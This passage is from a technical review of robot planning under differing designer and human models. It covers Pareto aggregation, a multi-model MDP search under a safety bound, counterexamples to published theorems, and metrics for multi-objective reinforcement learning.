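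Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, propose respecting unanimity only for choices about which everyone holds the same beliefs. They illustrate the need for this restriction with a duel that both men want to fight because each expects to win. They prove that, under their restricted principle, society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted average of their probabilities. A robot built this way would judge both parties' rewards by one set of beliefs. Mongin describes an impossibility result for the unrestricted principle, where an observer must respect every unanimous preference and maximise expected utility under a single belief. When individuals differ enough in beliefs and tastes, the observer must adopt one person's beliefs or one person's utilities, and under the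 strong form of the principle no such observer exists.

Critch and Russell's robot avoids this result because it uses Alice's beliefs to judge Alice's benefit and Bob's to judge Bob's, rather than applying one belief to everyone's rewards. Whether this is desirable depends on what the policy is for. Critch and Russell have in mind parties who are deciding whether to share a machine, and who will agree more readily if each expects 27 than if each expects 20. Both parties know that they disagree, and both accept the bet. This defence is much weaker for someone who works beside a robot, because that person usually hasn't negotiated anything and may never have heard the designer's view of the dynamics.

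Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a milder restriction that keeps more of the Pareto principle. They allow people to have different beliefs, but require that some single belief could justify everyone's preference. They argue that trade based on different tastes is fine because tastes can't be wrong, whereas trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is mistaken. Their test rejects the cake bet. It also rejects the switch from always waiting to waiting once and then going, because the designer gains only if e is below 1 and the human avoids a loss only if e is exactly 1.

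Shared beliefs can be misleading too. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Someone who draws a white ball will think that the other person probably drew a black one, and therefore that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. If both people report that an odd total is more likely, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two and their shared opinion is wrong. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to the principle of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, which can force society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would drop after pooling their private information.

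Some people may be too unsure to settle on one set of probabilities and instead consider several possible. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) cites an earlier result that society can then take everyone's tastes into account only if at least one set is acceptable to everyone. It proves that, under another version of the Pareto principle, even complete agreement on the possible sets isn't enough.

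For the robot, the choice of dynamics model depends on what the human's reward function represents. If it describes what she wants, and the designer's dynamics are known to be accurate, the engineer should compute her return with those dynamics, which respects her preferences without relying on her mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. This also restores the single occupancy measure, so the polygon and the methods that depend on it apply again. If the function describes what she expects the robot to do, the calculation must also use her own dynamics, because whether she is surprised depends on what she believes. Explicable planning is an example of this second case, so it has to use both models.

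### Several transition models at once

If the designer and the human agree on the dynamics, an engineer can take a weighted sum of their reward functions and solve an ordinary MDP. Maximising the weighted sum of their expected returns is much harder when each return is computed under different dynamics. Operations researchers call this problem a multi-model MDP. They usually study it for other settings, such as when a doctor has several conflicting estimates of how a disease progresses and wants one treatment policy that does well on average. *Infinite-Horizon MMDPs* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) cites proofs that the problem is NP-hard both with and without a fixed number of steps.

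Grand-Clément notes that, when the robot may use memory, maximising the weighted sum of discounted returns is NP-hard even with two models, each with a weight of one half. Maximising the lower of the two returns is also NP-hard. The returns achievable with memory form a convex set, so a corner search could still look for the Pareto front by choosing weights, but each step would require solving an NP-hard problem.

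*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) points out that ordinary dynamic programming fails when the robot doesn't know which model is true, because a state then has no single value. The paper's method repeatedly adjusts the weights on the models and improves the policy. It never makes the policy worse, but it can stop at one that is only locally optimal.

Even among policies without memory, the best one can be random. In the go-or-wait example with equal weights, the best stationary policy goes with probability 0.24 and gives each party about 0.76, for a total of 1.52. Both deterministic stationary policies total only 1, while waiting once and then going, which requires memory, totals 1.9.

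Computer scientists study a closely related problem, in which a robot must reach a goal without knowing which of several environments it is in. The environments share their states and actions, and the true one never changes. *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026) surveys the results. In one example, the right action in the first environment is the wrong one in the second, so any deterministic policy always fails in one of them, while choosing by coin toss succeeds half the time in both.

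In another of Raskin's examples, the robot must eventually commit to one of two actions, and the right one depends on which of two environments it is in. Before committing, it can repeat a test whose results have different frequencies in the two environments. More tests make a wrong guess less likely but never impossible, so the robot may need unlimited memory to do as well as possible.

Deciding whether one policy reaches the goal with certainty in every environment is PSPACE-complete, and therefore at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. If the number of environments is fixed, for instance at two, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Intermediate probabilities of success are harder, because deciding even approximately whether a policy can achieve a given one is NP-hard with just two environments. Raskin reports that nobody knows whether the exact version is decidable.

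Discounting makes approximation possible because later rewards count for little. With a factor of 0.9 and no negative rewards, the rewards after the first 44 steps add less than 1% of the largest possible total. But a robot with two actions and two possible next states at each step could have about 3 × 10²⁶ histories by then. Hanni and colleagues avoid this growth by considering only deterministic stationary policies. In the go-or-wait example, the only such policies are always going and always waiting.

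## Exact search under a safety bound

Even small problems have billions of deterministic stationary policies, so evaluating every one in both models and comparing the results is impractical. In *Safe Explicable Planning*, Hanni and colleagues use the safety bound to skip most of these policies without losing any that belong in the answer.

### The problem and its Pareto set

Let V_D(π, s) be the value of policy π from state s in the designer's model, and V_H(π, s) its value in the human's. Let V_D*(s) be the highest designer's value that any policy achieves from s. A policy meets the safety bound if

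V_D(π, s) ≥ δ · V_D*(s) in every state s,

where δ is a fraction that the designer chooses. The aim is to make the human's values as high as possible among the policies that meet the bound. One such policy may have a higher human's value in some states and a lower one in others, so the answer is a set. It contains every policy that meets the bound and that no other qualifying policy dominates on the human's values.

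This set can differ from the Pareto set for the two returns, because exceeding the bound doesn't count in a policy's favor. *Safe Explicable Robot Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) says in the abstract of an early version that the solution lies on the Pareto frontier. This is almost true if policies are compared by both parties' values in every state. Any policy at least as good for both parties in every state as one in the set would also meet the bound, so it could be better only by giving the designer more while matching the human's value in every state. But the claim can be false if policies are compared by their returns from a fixed start state, as the delivery example below shows.

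### Pruning actions

The program begins by solving the designer's MDP. Let Q_D*(s, a) be the designer's value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The program removes a from s if

Q_D*(s, a) < δ · V_D*(s).

No policy that meets the bound uses a removed action. A policy that takes a in s is worth at most Q_D*(s, a) there, because the best it can do afterwards is act optimally. If Q_D*(s, a) is below the bound, the policy's value in s is too.

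The surviving actions can still combine into a policy that misses the bound, because their losses add up. At δ = 0.92, the delivery robot needs a designer's value of at least 18.4 in the hall and 9.2 in the room. Driving politely in the hall and then acting optimally is worth 19, and going wide in the room is worth 9.3, so both actions survive. But the policy that combines them, polite-wide, is worth only 18.37 from the hall, below the required 18.4.

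Stricter rules avoid this problem but exclude some permitted policies. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, wanted software that offers a doctor several treatments at each stage, all of them safe to choose. One of their rules keeps an action only if its immediate reward, plus δ times the optimal value of what follows, reaches the bound. At δ = 0.92, driving politely scores 10 + 0.9 × 9.2 = 18.28, so the rule removes it. The remaining policies, fast-short and fast-wide, both meet the bound, but the rule has also excluded polite-short, which meets it too.

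Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, limit the total loss to a fixed amount L by keeping only actions within (1 − γ)L of the best value in each state. Even if every step loses that much forever, the discounted losses add up to at most L. With L = 1.6, which is 8% of 20, each action may lose at most 0.16. Only fast-short remains, although going wide would lower the designer's value from the hall by only 0.63. Wray and colleagues describe the rule as a worst-case guarantee that users can relax.

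Under either of these stricter rules, every combination of the remaining actions is safe, so an engineer can solve the human's MDP over those actions with standard software. Hanni and colleagues keep all the permitted policies, so they have to search through combinations of actions.

### Searching down from the designer's optimum

The search starts from a policy that is optimal for the designer and changes one action at a time. It only makes changes that do not raise the designer's value:

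1. Put the designer's optimal policy in a queue.
2. Take a policy π from the queue. For each state s and each other surviving action a, compute the designer's value of taking a once in s and then following π. If this is no higher than V_D(π, s), the policy that always takes a in s, and otherwise copies π, is a child of π.
3. Evaluate each child in the designer's model. If it misses the bound in any state, discard it and do not look at its children.
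4. Evaluate the other children in the human's model and add them to the queue. Also add them to a list of candidates, and delete any candidate that another one dominates on the human's values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

Hanni and colleagues call this structure a policy descent tree. Step 3 is safe because the designer's value for a child policy is no higher than for its parent in any state. If the robot starts in s and uses the child's action on the first step only, then returns to the parent policy, the designer's value does not rise, by the test in step 2. If it starts in any other state, the value is unchanged. Using the child's action on the first two steps is then no better for the designer than using it on the first step alone, and so on. Repeating this forever gives the child policy, so its value is no higher than the parent's. This is the proof of the standard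 policy improvement theorem with the inequalities reversed.

*On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) notes that two policies that differ in only one state are always comparable in this way, although policies in general need not be. Dadashi, Taïga and colleagues (2019), in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, show that gradually shifting from one such policy to the other moves the values along a straight line, and no state's value rises while another's falls.

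If a child misses the bound in some state, all its descendants miss it in that state too, so the search can discard the whole branch.

### Why the search is complete

The search finds the exact set only if it can reach every permitted policy without passing through a discarded one. To show that it can, take any policy π that meets the bound and differs from the designer's optimal policy in k states. In at least one of these states, switching π to the optimal policy's action must leave the designer's value in every state at least as high as before.

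Suppose instead that each of the k switches, made alone, lowered the designer's value in the state where it was made. The step-by-step argument also works for several switches at once, so making all k would lower the designer's value in those states too. But making all k produces the designer's optimal policy, which can't be worse than π in any state.

So the program could make one harmless switch, and the new policy would still meet the bound because the designer's value has not fallen in any state. The new policy differs from the optimum in k − 1 states, so repeating the argument leads to the optimum in k switches. In reverse, these switches form a path from the root of the tree to π, and every policy on the path meets the bound. Each step also passes the test in step 2. If undoing a switch looked like an improvement for the designer, the older policy would be strictly better in that state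 by the policy improvement theorem, but it isn't.

The published induction assumes that the search expands every policy with k changes, which is false once the search discards branches. The result still holds because only policies that meet the bound have to be on the path.

The search therefore evaluates every policy that meets the bound, and comparing these policies' values under the human's reward model gives the exact set. The same proof shows that the method saves work only on policies that miss the bound, so a loose bound that nearly every policy meets would leave little to skip.

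The search must include the first policy as a candidate, but the published pseudocode tests only children. At δ = 0.96, the delivery robot needs 19.2 in the hall and 9.6 in the room. The first policy, fast-short, meets this bound. Polite-short fails in the hall and fast-wide fails in the room, so a program that followed the pseudocode literally would return nothing.

The program must also record which policies it has visited. Otherwise, it could reach the same policy repeatedly by making the same eight changes in up to 40,320 different orders. It could also move back and forth forever between two policies with equal designer's values, because the test in step 2 allows ties. If the test didn't allow ties, the search could miss a policy that is as good as the first one for the designer and much better for the human.

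### Why not start from the human's optimum

A local search can miss the best permitted policy. Such a search might start from the policy the human likes best, since the aim is to stay close to it, then change one action at a time, accept only changes that raise the designer's value, and stop when the bound holds.

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by the back stairs or through a lobby, where it can greet people or hurry past. The stairs pay the designer 27.5. Going by the lobby pays 20, followed by 8 for greeting or 10 for hurrying. The human gets 5 from the stairs, 10 from a greeting and 0 from anything else. With no discount and δ = 0.9, the designer's value must be at least 27 at the start and 9 in the lobby:

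| Policy | Designer's values (start, lobby) | Human's values (start, lobby) | Meets the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| lobby, greet | 28, 8 | 10, 10 | no |
| lobby, hurry | 30, 10 | 0, 0 | yes |
| stairs, hurry | 27.5, 10 | 5, 0 | yes |
| stairs, greet | 27.5, 8 | 5, 10 | no |

The upward search starts from the first row. It rejects taking the stairs, because that would lower the designer's value from 28 to 27.5. Hurrying raises the designer's value, and the resulting policy meets the bound but gives the human nothing. Continuing upwards from the second row doesn't help, because taking the stairs would then lower the designer's value by 2.5. The search therefore never reaches the policy that takes the stairs and would hurry in the lobby, which gives the human 5.

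In the lobby, the missed policy is better for the designer than the starting policy, but at the start it is worse. *Lower Bounds for Policy Iteration on Multi-action MDPs* (2020) points out that policy iteration, the standard method of repeated improvement, cannot necessarily reach every policy that dominates the one it starts from, so it may miss even a policy that is better everywhere.

Starting at the human's optimum and moving down in the human's values avoids this trap, but the program can't discard a branch when a policy fails the bound. At δ = 0.92, the delivery robot's polite-wide policy fails the bound, but its neighbour fast-wide, which is lower in the human's values, meets it. The search would have to continue through forbidden policies, which are usually the vast majority. The designer's optimum is the only starting point with a downward path through permitted policies to every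 permitted policy.

### The delivery robot at two bounds

At δ = 0.92, pruning removes nothing. From fast-short, the search reaches polite-short and fast-wide, which both meet the bound. Both lead to polite-wide, which fails the bound in the hall. At δ = 0.94, the thresholds are 18.8 in the hall and 9.4 in the room. Going wide in the room is worth only 9.3, so pruning removes it, leaving only fast-short and polite-short.

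| Policy | Designer's values (hall, room) | Human's values (hall, room) | δ = 0.92 | δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast-short | 20, 10 | 0, 0 | dominated | dominated |
| polite-short | 19, 10 | 1, 0 | dominated | returned |
| fast-wide | 19.37, 9.3 | 4.5, 5 | returned | misses the bound |
| polite-wide | 18.37, 9.3 | 5.5, 5 | misses the bound | misses the bound |

Raising δ from 0.92 to 0.94, which is meant to protect the designer, leaves both parties worse off when starting from the hall. Fast-wide keeps almost 97% of the designer's optimal value from the hall but only 93% from the room, so the higher bound rules it out. The search then chooses polite-short, which fast-wide dominates from the hall.

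Whether this is a fault depends on how the robot will be used. If people may restart it in the room, the designer risks losing 7% there. If it always starts in the hall, an engineer could apply the bound only in the hall, and the search would return fast-wide at δ = 0.94. The tree search would still be complete, because a step down the tree never raises the value of any state. The pruning rule would have to stop removing actions in the room, or it would still forbid going wide.

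### When optimal values are negative

A fractional bound works only when the designer's optimal values are positive. If the best value in some state is −10, keeping 90% of it would mean reaching −9, which no policy can do. Even the designer's optimal policy fails the bound, so the program prunes every action in that state. If the best value is 0, the bound allows no loss, however low the designer sets δ.

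Negative values are common when rewards represent time, energy or distance. Suppose a robot loses 1 per step and gets 1,000 at a goal 100 steps away, with a discount factor of 0.9. At the start, the discounted goal reward is about 0.03 and the discounted step losses add up to almost 10, so the optimal value is about −10. One of the test problems below has similar rewards, but Hanni and colleagues presumably used a discount factor closer to 1, because their search found policies that met the bound.

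Even with positive values, the bound depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale. Suppose the designer adds 10 to both rewards in the delivery robot's room. Every policy's return from the hall rises by 9, so the differences between policies stay the same. But going wide now keeps 19.3 out of 20 in the room, and polite-wide keeps 27.37 out of 29 from the hall. All four policies meet the bound at δ = 0.94, and the search returns polite-wide instead of polite-short.

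Milani Fard and Pineau use the same kind of fractional bound, but the rewards in their randomly generated test problems were never negative, so the optimal policy always met the bound there. They also note that an additive limit on the loss would work in much the same way:

V_D(π, s) ≥ V_D*(s) − L in every state s.

The proofs for pruning and tree search require only that each state have some threshold, so an engineer can use this version without changing the method. With L = 1, the delivery search returns fast-wide whether or not the designer adds 10 to the rewards in the room.

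In the follow-up, *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni and colleagues replace the fraction with a fixed minimum for the designer's return and set separate limits on safety costs. This works with negative returns, but the limits apply to averages over the starting states, so they are no longer guaranteed to hold for each state.

### The cliff and wumpus experiments

Hanni and colleagues tested the search on three simulated problems. In one, the small cliff world, a robot crosses a 4-by-5 grid to a goal, and the direct route runs along the edge of a cliff. In the designer's model, each move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot in place. Ordinary cells carry a penalty of 1, the goal gives a reward of 100 and falling carries a penalty of 100. The human believes that moves succeed only 70% of the time and that the robot veers to each side 10% of the time, which would make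 the edge dangerous. The human's reward function also includes a penalty of 10 for most of the cells beside the cliff and 5 for most of those in the next row.

The large cliff world has the same layout but with 100 columns and goal and cliff rewards ten times as large. In the wumpus world, the robot must leave a cave of 5 by 5 cells while a monster, the wumpus, moves towards it. The reward is 30 for each of two gold coins, 100 for reaching the exit, −100 for meeting the wumpus, and −0.1 for every step. The robot's moves always succeed in the designer's model, but the human believes they can go wrong as in the cliff world.

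The small cliff world has 16 states in which the robot must choose among four actions, so there are 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) policies. The two larger problems have 301 and 2,116 such states, far too many for an exact search. Hanni and colleagues therefore sorted these states into 10 and 15 groups, respectively, and made the robot choose the same action in every state in a group. The results for these two problems are exact only under that restriction.

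| Problem | δ | Policies evaluated without pruning | Policies evaluated with pruning | Minutes with pruning | Policies returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cliff | 1.00 | 8,448 | 256 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Small cliff | 0.95 | 8,448 | 2,816 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Small cliff | 0.93 | 8,448 | 7,424 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Small cliff | 0.90 | about 169,000 | about 149,000 | 90.3 | 3 |
| Small cliff | 0.85 | about 313,000 | about 274,000 | 164.2 | 3 |
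| Large cliff, grouped | 1.00 | 368 | 16 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Large cliff, grouped | 0.95 | 1,846 | 1,677 | 18.2 | 3 |
| Large cliff, grouped | 0.90 | 2,268 | 2,060 | 25.0 | 2 |
| Wumpus, grouped | 0.95 | 61 | 13 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Wumpus, grouped | 0.93 | 1,489 | 179 | 4.1 | 25 |
| Wumpus, grouped | 0.90 | about 24,000 | 729 | 42.1 | 197 |

The tests ran on a dual-core laptop. In the small cliff world at δ = 0.90, the search evaluated about 27 policies a second and finished in 90 minutes. Checking all 4.3 billion policies at that rate would take about five years. But the grid has only 20 cells, and the search time rose from 4 minutes to 90 when δ fell from 0.93 to 0.90.

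At δ = 1, the bound allows the designer no loss, yet 256 policies met it. This fits a grid in which eight states have two equally good actions, since 2⁸ = 256. The search returned the one that ranked highest under the human's model. The larger count without pruning also fits, because the program would then have to evaluate and reject every policy that takes one suboptimal action. There are 8 × 3 × 256 = 6,144 of these for states with one optimal action and 8 × 2 × 128 = 2,048 for states with two. Adding the 256 optimal policies gives 8,448, the number reported, so the program must have counted each policy only once.

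The count without pruning stayed at 8,448 down to δ = 0.93. It would have risen if any suboptimal policy had met the bound, because the search would then have examined that policy's children. Letting the designer's values fall by up to 7% therefore did not benefit the human in this problem.

Pruning avoided most of the policy evaluations when the bound was tight. At δ = 0.90, it still reduced the wumpus search from about 24,000 policies to 729, but it avoided only 12% of the evaluations in the small cliff world because almost every action there was acceptable on its own.

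Loosening the safety bound can also reduce the number of policies the search returns, because a newly permitted policy can dominate policies that were previously in the set. In the large cliff world, the set shrank from three policies to two when δ fell from 0.95 to 0.90.

In both cliff worlds, the designer's optimal policy followed the edge and the human's stayed as far from it as possible. The policies that the search returned kept the robot between these two extremes. In the small world at δ = 0.90, the search returned three policies, which were worth 37.1, 28.8 and 13.6 to the human in the corner beside the cliff farthest from the goal. The policy worth 13.6 stayed in the set because it was slightly better in safer cells. For example, in the corner away from the cliff at the same end, it was worth 68.5, against 67.9 and 68.3 for the other two. If every run began beside the cliff, comparing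 the human's returns would leave only the policy worth 37.1.

In the wumpus world, the designer's optimal policy collected both coins while staying close to the wumpus, whereas the human's kept away and collected only one. At δ = 0.90, the search returned 197 of the 729 policies it evaluated. From these, Hanni and colleagues picked the policy with the greatest average distance from the wumpus on its most likely path. This policy collected both coins and stayed away from the wumpus, but took a longer route.

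### Setting a table

The experiment with a physical robot used the napkin problem, in which a vase stands between the robot's arm and the person. In the designer's model, reaching straight past the vase to put the napkin by the person's plate always tips the vase over. The robot can instead drive closer to the person or try to move the vase out of the way. Trying to move the vase works 90% of the time, tips it over 5% of the time and has no effect the other 5%. Most other actions succeed 90% of the time. In the human's model, the robot can reach anywhere on the table from where it stands, wherever the vase is.

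The designer's optimal policy had two steps: the robot picked up the napkin and put it beside the vase, away from the person. At δ = 0.85, the robot picked up the napkin, drove round to the person's side and put it next to the plate. At δ = 0.80, it moved the vase first, then picked up the napkin and put it next to the plate. Both behaviours came from a faster greedy search that returns a single policy, so they demonstrate the safety bound but do not test the exact search.

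The looser bound led to a riskier plan, in which the robot moves the vase instead of driving round and has a 5% chance of spilling water on each attempt. The added risk has no obvious benefit for the person. Both plans take three steps and leave the napkin by the plate, and in the human's model driving round and moving the vase are equally unnecessary. As described, the two plans should therefore be worth the same to her from the start.

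The safety bound permits this because it limits the average loss, and a small chance of an accident adds little to that average. Hanni and colleagues assume that unsafe behaviour leads to low expected returns in the designer's model. That assumption holds for reaching straight past the vase, which always causes a spill. For rarer accidents, the designer would need a much larger penalty or a separate limit on their probability.

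## Faster searches and what they guarantee

The exact search took 90 minutes on a grid of 20 cells because it evaluates every policy that meets the safety bound. Faster methods evaluate only a few policies or learn policies by trial and error. They can handle much larger problems, but their guarantees are weaker, and one published guarantee is wrong.

### A greedy search

For engineers who need only one policy from the Pareto set, Hanni and colleagues give a greedy search:

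1. Start from the designer's optimal policy.
2. Compute the human's values for the current policy.
3. Go through the states and the actions that survived pruning. For each action a in state s, compute the human's value of taking a once in s and then following the current policy. If this is no lower than the value of the current action, and the changed policy still meets the safety bound in every state, adopt the change.
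4. Repeat from step 2 until a whole pass changes nothing.

Without the bound, this is ordinary policy iteration in the human's model, so the human's values never fall in any state. The published pseudocode would run forever, because replacing an action with itself passes both tests and counts as a change. Requiring a strict gain for the human fixes this.

The greedy search is much faster than the exact search. In the small cliff world at δ = 0.90, it evaluated 19 policies in about half a second, while the exact search evaluated about 149,000. In the grouped wumpus world at the same bound, it evaluated 5 policies in 12 seconds, while the exact search took 42 minutes. In the small cliff world, the greedy search found one of the three policies that the exact search returned, but not the one worth most to the human in the corner beside the cliff.

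### How the search gets stuck

Hanni and colleagues state as a theorem that the greedy search always ends in the Pareto set that the exact search finds. The delivery robot is a counterexample. At δ = 0.92, the designer needs at least 18.4 in the hall and 9.2 in the room, and the result depends on which state the search tries first:

| Order | Change tried | Designer's values (hall, room) | Result |
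|---|---|---|---|
| Hall first | hall to polite | 19, 10 | accepted |
| | room to wide | 18.37, 9.3 | rejected |
| Room first | room to wide | 19.37, 9.3 | accepted |
| | hall to polite | 18.37, 9.3 | rejected |

If the search tries the hall first, it stops at polite-short, which is worth 1 to the human in the hall and 0 in the room. Fast-wide also meets the bound and is worth 4.5 and 5, so polite-short is not in the Pareto set. Reaching fast-wide from there would require the robot to drive fast in the hall again, but that change alone lowers the human's value from 1 to 0, so the search rejects it. If the search tries the room first, it finds fast-wide.

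The human can lose an unlimited amount this way. If the wide way were worth 500 to her instead of 5, the search could still stop at polite-short and give her 1 from the hall instead of 450.

The proof assumes that the search has stopped at a policy outside the Pareto set, so some permitted policy dominates it. It follows that in some state, switching to the better policy's action would raise the human's value. The proof then treats this switch as permitted because the better policy meets the bound. But the search changes only that one action, and the resulting policy may miss the bound. Here, fast-wide dominates polite-short, but switching only from short to wide gives polite-wide, which misses the bound.

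The theorem does hold when every combination of the surviving actions meets the bound. The search can then make any improvement it finds, and it ends at the human's best policy over those actions.

### Repairing the greedy search

An engineer can run the search several times, visiting the states in a different order each time, and discard any result that another dominates. For the delivery robot, two orders are enough. In the small cliff world, each run takes less than a second, but the 16 states have about 2 × 10¹³ orders, so an engineer could try only a sample.

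Another repair is to try changing the actions in two states at once when no single change works. This takes the delivery robot straight from polite-short to fast-wide. With 16 states and four actions in each, a policy has 48 neighbours that differ in one state and 1,080 that differ in two.

A search that changes up to two states at once can still miss the best policy. Suppose a robot passes through three rooms, rewards are not discounted, and the designer's reward can fall by at most 2. Courtesy in the first room lowers the designer's reward by 2 and raises the human's by 3, while in each of the other rooms it lowers the designer's by 1 and raises the human's by 2. A search that starts by making the robot courteous in the first room stops there, with a gain of 3 for the human. Courtesy in only the other two rooms would give her 4, but reaching that policy requires changing all three rooms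 at once.

The stricter pruning rules, which leave only safe combinations of actions, also restore the guarantee, but only among the policies they allow. At δ = 0.92, the greedy search under Milani Fard and Pineau's rule finds fast-wide in either order.

An engineer can also check a result by solving the human's MDP over the surviving actions while ignoring the bound. The human's values in that solution are upper limits for every permitted policy. For the delivery robot, these limits are 5.5 in the hall and 5 in the room. Polite-short is far below them, at 1 and 0, which suggests that the search missed something. Fast-wide is close, at 4.5 and 5. A large gap is only a warning, because policies that satisfy the bound may be unable to reach the limits.

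### Grouping similar states

Grouping states by features such as distance to the cliff made the larger test problems manageable. Because the robot takes the same action in every state in a group, the large cliff world has only 4¹⁰ policies, about a million, instead of 4³⁰¹. Hanni and colleagues argue that the guarantees still hold if the states in each group are "correlated" in action selection, but they do not settle what happens when this is only roughly true.

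A poor choice of groups can remove the best policies. Suppose an engineer put the delivery robot's hall and room in one group, with one action for hurrying (fast or short) and one for courtesy (polite or wide). Only fast-short and polite-wide would remain. At δ = 0.92, polite-wide misses the bound, so the search would return fast-short, which gives the human nothing.

The proofs for the exact search carry over if, in both models, all states in a group have the same rewards for each action and the same chances of moving to each group. The groups then behave like single states in a smaller MDP. The cliff groups probably don't satisfy this condition, since only the end cells in a long row of grouped cells lead out sideways. When the condition fails, changing the action for a group can raise the designer's value in one state and lower it in another, so the argument that the search reaches every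 permitted policy no longer holds.

Even if the condition holds, the search considers only policies that treat grouped states alike, so it can miss the best policy. Suppose the delivery robot is equally likely to arrive in either of two identical rooms, and courtesy in the hall is worth 3 to the human instead of 1. At δ = 0.92, driving politely and going wide in both rooms misses the bound, as before. Driving politely and going wide in only one room gives the designer 18.685 from the hall, which meets the bound, and gives the human 5.25. The best permitted policy that treats the rooms alike is fast-wide, which gives her 4.5. Because the robot is equally likely to arrive in either room, going wide in only one has the same effect as tossing a coin to decide whether to go wide.

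### Measuring a learned front

A robot whose joints can take any angle has infinitely many states, so no program can list its policies. Engineers instead use deep reinforcement learning, which represents the policy as a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters to increase the return in simulated runs. Multi-objective versions approximate the Pareto front by learning many policies or one adjustable policy. The four methods below use a single environment with several reward functions, so they apply when the designer and the human agree on the dynamics.

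Nobody knows the true front for most of these problems, so researchers compare methods by scores. The most common is hypervolume. With two reward functions, this is the area of the region that the found policies dominate, measured from a reference point that the researcher chooses. Another score, expected utility, is the average weighted sum that the best policy in the set achieves when the weights are random. The delivery front has three policies if the robot may not randomise, and its scores are easy to compute:

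| Policies found | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (18, −1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 105.5 | 8.5 | 12.22 |
| polite-wide only | 101.0 | 2.4 | 11.94 |
| fast-short and fast-wide | 87.2 | 8.2 | 11.97 |

With the reference point at (0, 0), polite-wide alone scores 96% of the full hypervolume, even though two of the three policies are missing and polite-wide fails to meet the safety bound at δ = 0.92. With the reference point at (18, −1), it scores only 28%, and the two-policy set scores much higher. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) warns that the choice of reference point and the scaling of returns can each have a large effect. Expected utility needs no reference point, as *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but polite-wide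 alone still scores 98% of the maximum. Expected utility also gives no credit for unsupported policies, because it relies on weighted sums.

If the maximum hypervolume is known, any set that scores below it is incomplete. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) computes the maximum for its simpler problems by checking every possible allocation. Where that is impossible, the highest score so far shows only that one method did better than the others. A set can also reach the maximum and still be incomplete. For example, fast-short adds no area when hypervolume is measured from (0, 0), because its return for the human is 0, so a set missing only fast-short would get a perfect score.

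Researchers also report sparsity, which is based on the distances between neighbouring points on the front. A low value is supposed to show dense coverage, but a cluster of nearly identical policies also has low sparsity. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, reports both hypervolume and sparsity.

### A population of policies

One way to approximate a front is to train many policies side by side. *PA2D-MORL* (Hu and Luo, 2024) starts with random policies and trains each for a while on a different weighted sum. In every later generation, it divides the plane of returns into sectors, ranks the policies in each sector by distance from a reference point, and picks one of the best at random for more training. In the last generations, it uses half of its updates to train policies next to the largest gaps in the front.

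Each selected policy moves in a direction that should improve both returns. Let g_D be the gradient of the designer's return, meaning the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest, and let g_H be the gradient of the human's. The program looks for the shortest vector of the form

α·g_D + (1 − α)·g_H, with α between 0 and 1.

For two reward functions, the answer is

α = (g_H − g_D)·g_H / |g_D − g_H|²,

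cut off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. If g_D is (2, 0) and g_H is (0, 1), then α is 0.2 and the direction is (0.4, 0.8). A small step that way raises both returns by the same amount, although the designer's gradient is twice as long.

If the shortest vector has length zero, the policy is Pareto-stationary, which means that to a first approximation no small change to its parameters improves both returns. Every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto-stationary when training can adjust the policy's parameters freely. But a Pareto-stationary policy may be far from Pareto-optimal, because a large change to its parameters might still improve both returns.

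### Tracking along the front

Training a whole population takes many simulated runs. Zhao, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL*, instead move a few policies along the front:

1. Train one policy for each reward function alone, to find the ends of the front.
2. From each end, train for a few episodes to raise the other returns while ignoring the one that the policy was best at. Then train for more episodes in the direction that improves every return, to get back to the front. Store the policy and repeat.
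3. Find the largest gaps, train a new policy to land inside each one, and track outwards from there.
4. Combine the stored policies and delete the dominated ones.

This search resembles the exact walk along the edges, but it takes approximate steps and doesn't check a list of neighbouring policies. Zhao and colleagues prove that the tracking step converges quickly to a neighbourhood of the stationary policies. They report from experiments, without proof, that the tracks cover the whole front.

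They compared the method with three population methods on simulated robots. In one task, a two-legged walker had to balance speed against energy use:

| Method | Hypervolume (× 10⁷) | Simulated steps (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking, with the TD7 learner | 2.04 | 11.2 |
| Tracking, with the PPO learner | 1.37 | 17.6 |
| PA2D-MORL | 1.31 | 41.9 |
| C-MORL | 1.21 | 41.9 |
| PGMORL | 1.11 | 41.9 |

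Much of the gain in hypervolume comes from the learning algorithm. The population methods all used PPO, and when the tracking method also used PPO, it was only slightly ahead of them, though it used less than half as many steps. On a four-legged robot, tracking with PPO scored 0.43 × 10⁶, below all three population methods, which scored between 0.68 × 10⁶ and 0.94 × 10⁶.

The tests also show that a front can have the best score and still have gaps. The walker's score of 2.04, which already beat every competitor, came from filling one gap in step 3. Filling six raised it to 2.20, so the earlier front was incomplete. Sparsity can also be misleading, since on a simulated half-cheetah C-MORL had the best sparsity of the six methods tested but the worst hypervolume.

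### One policy for every weighting

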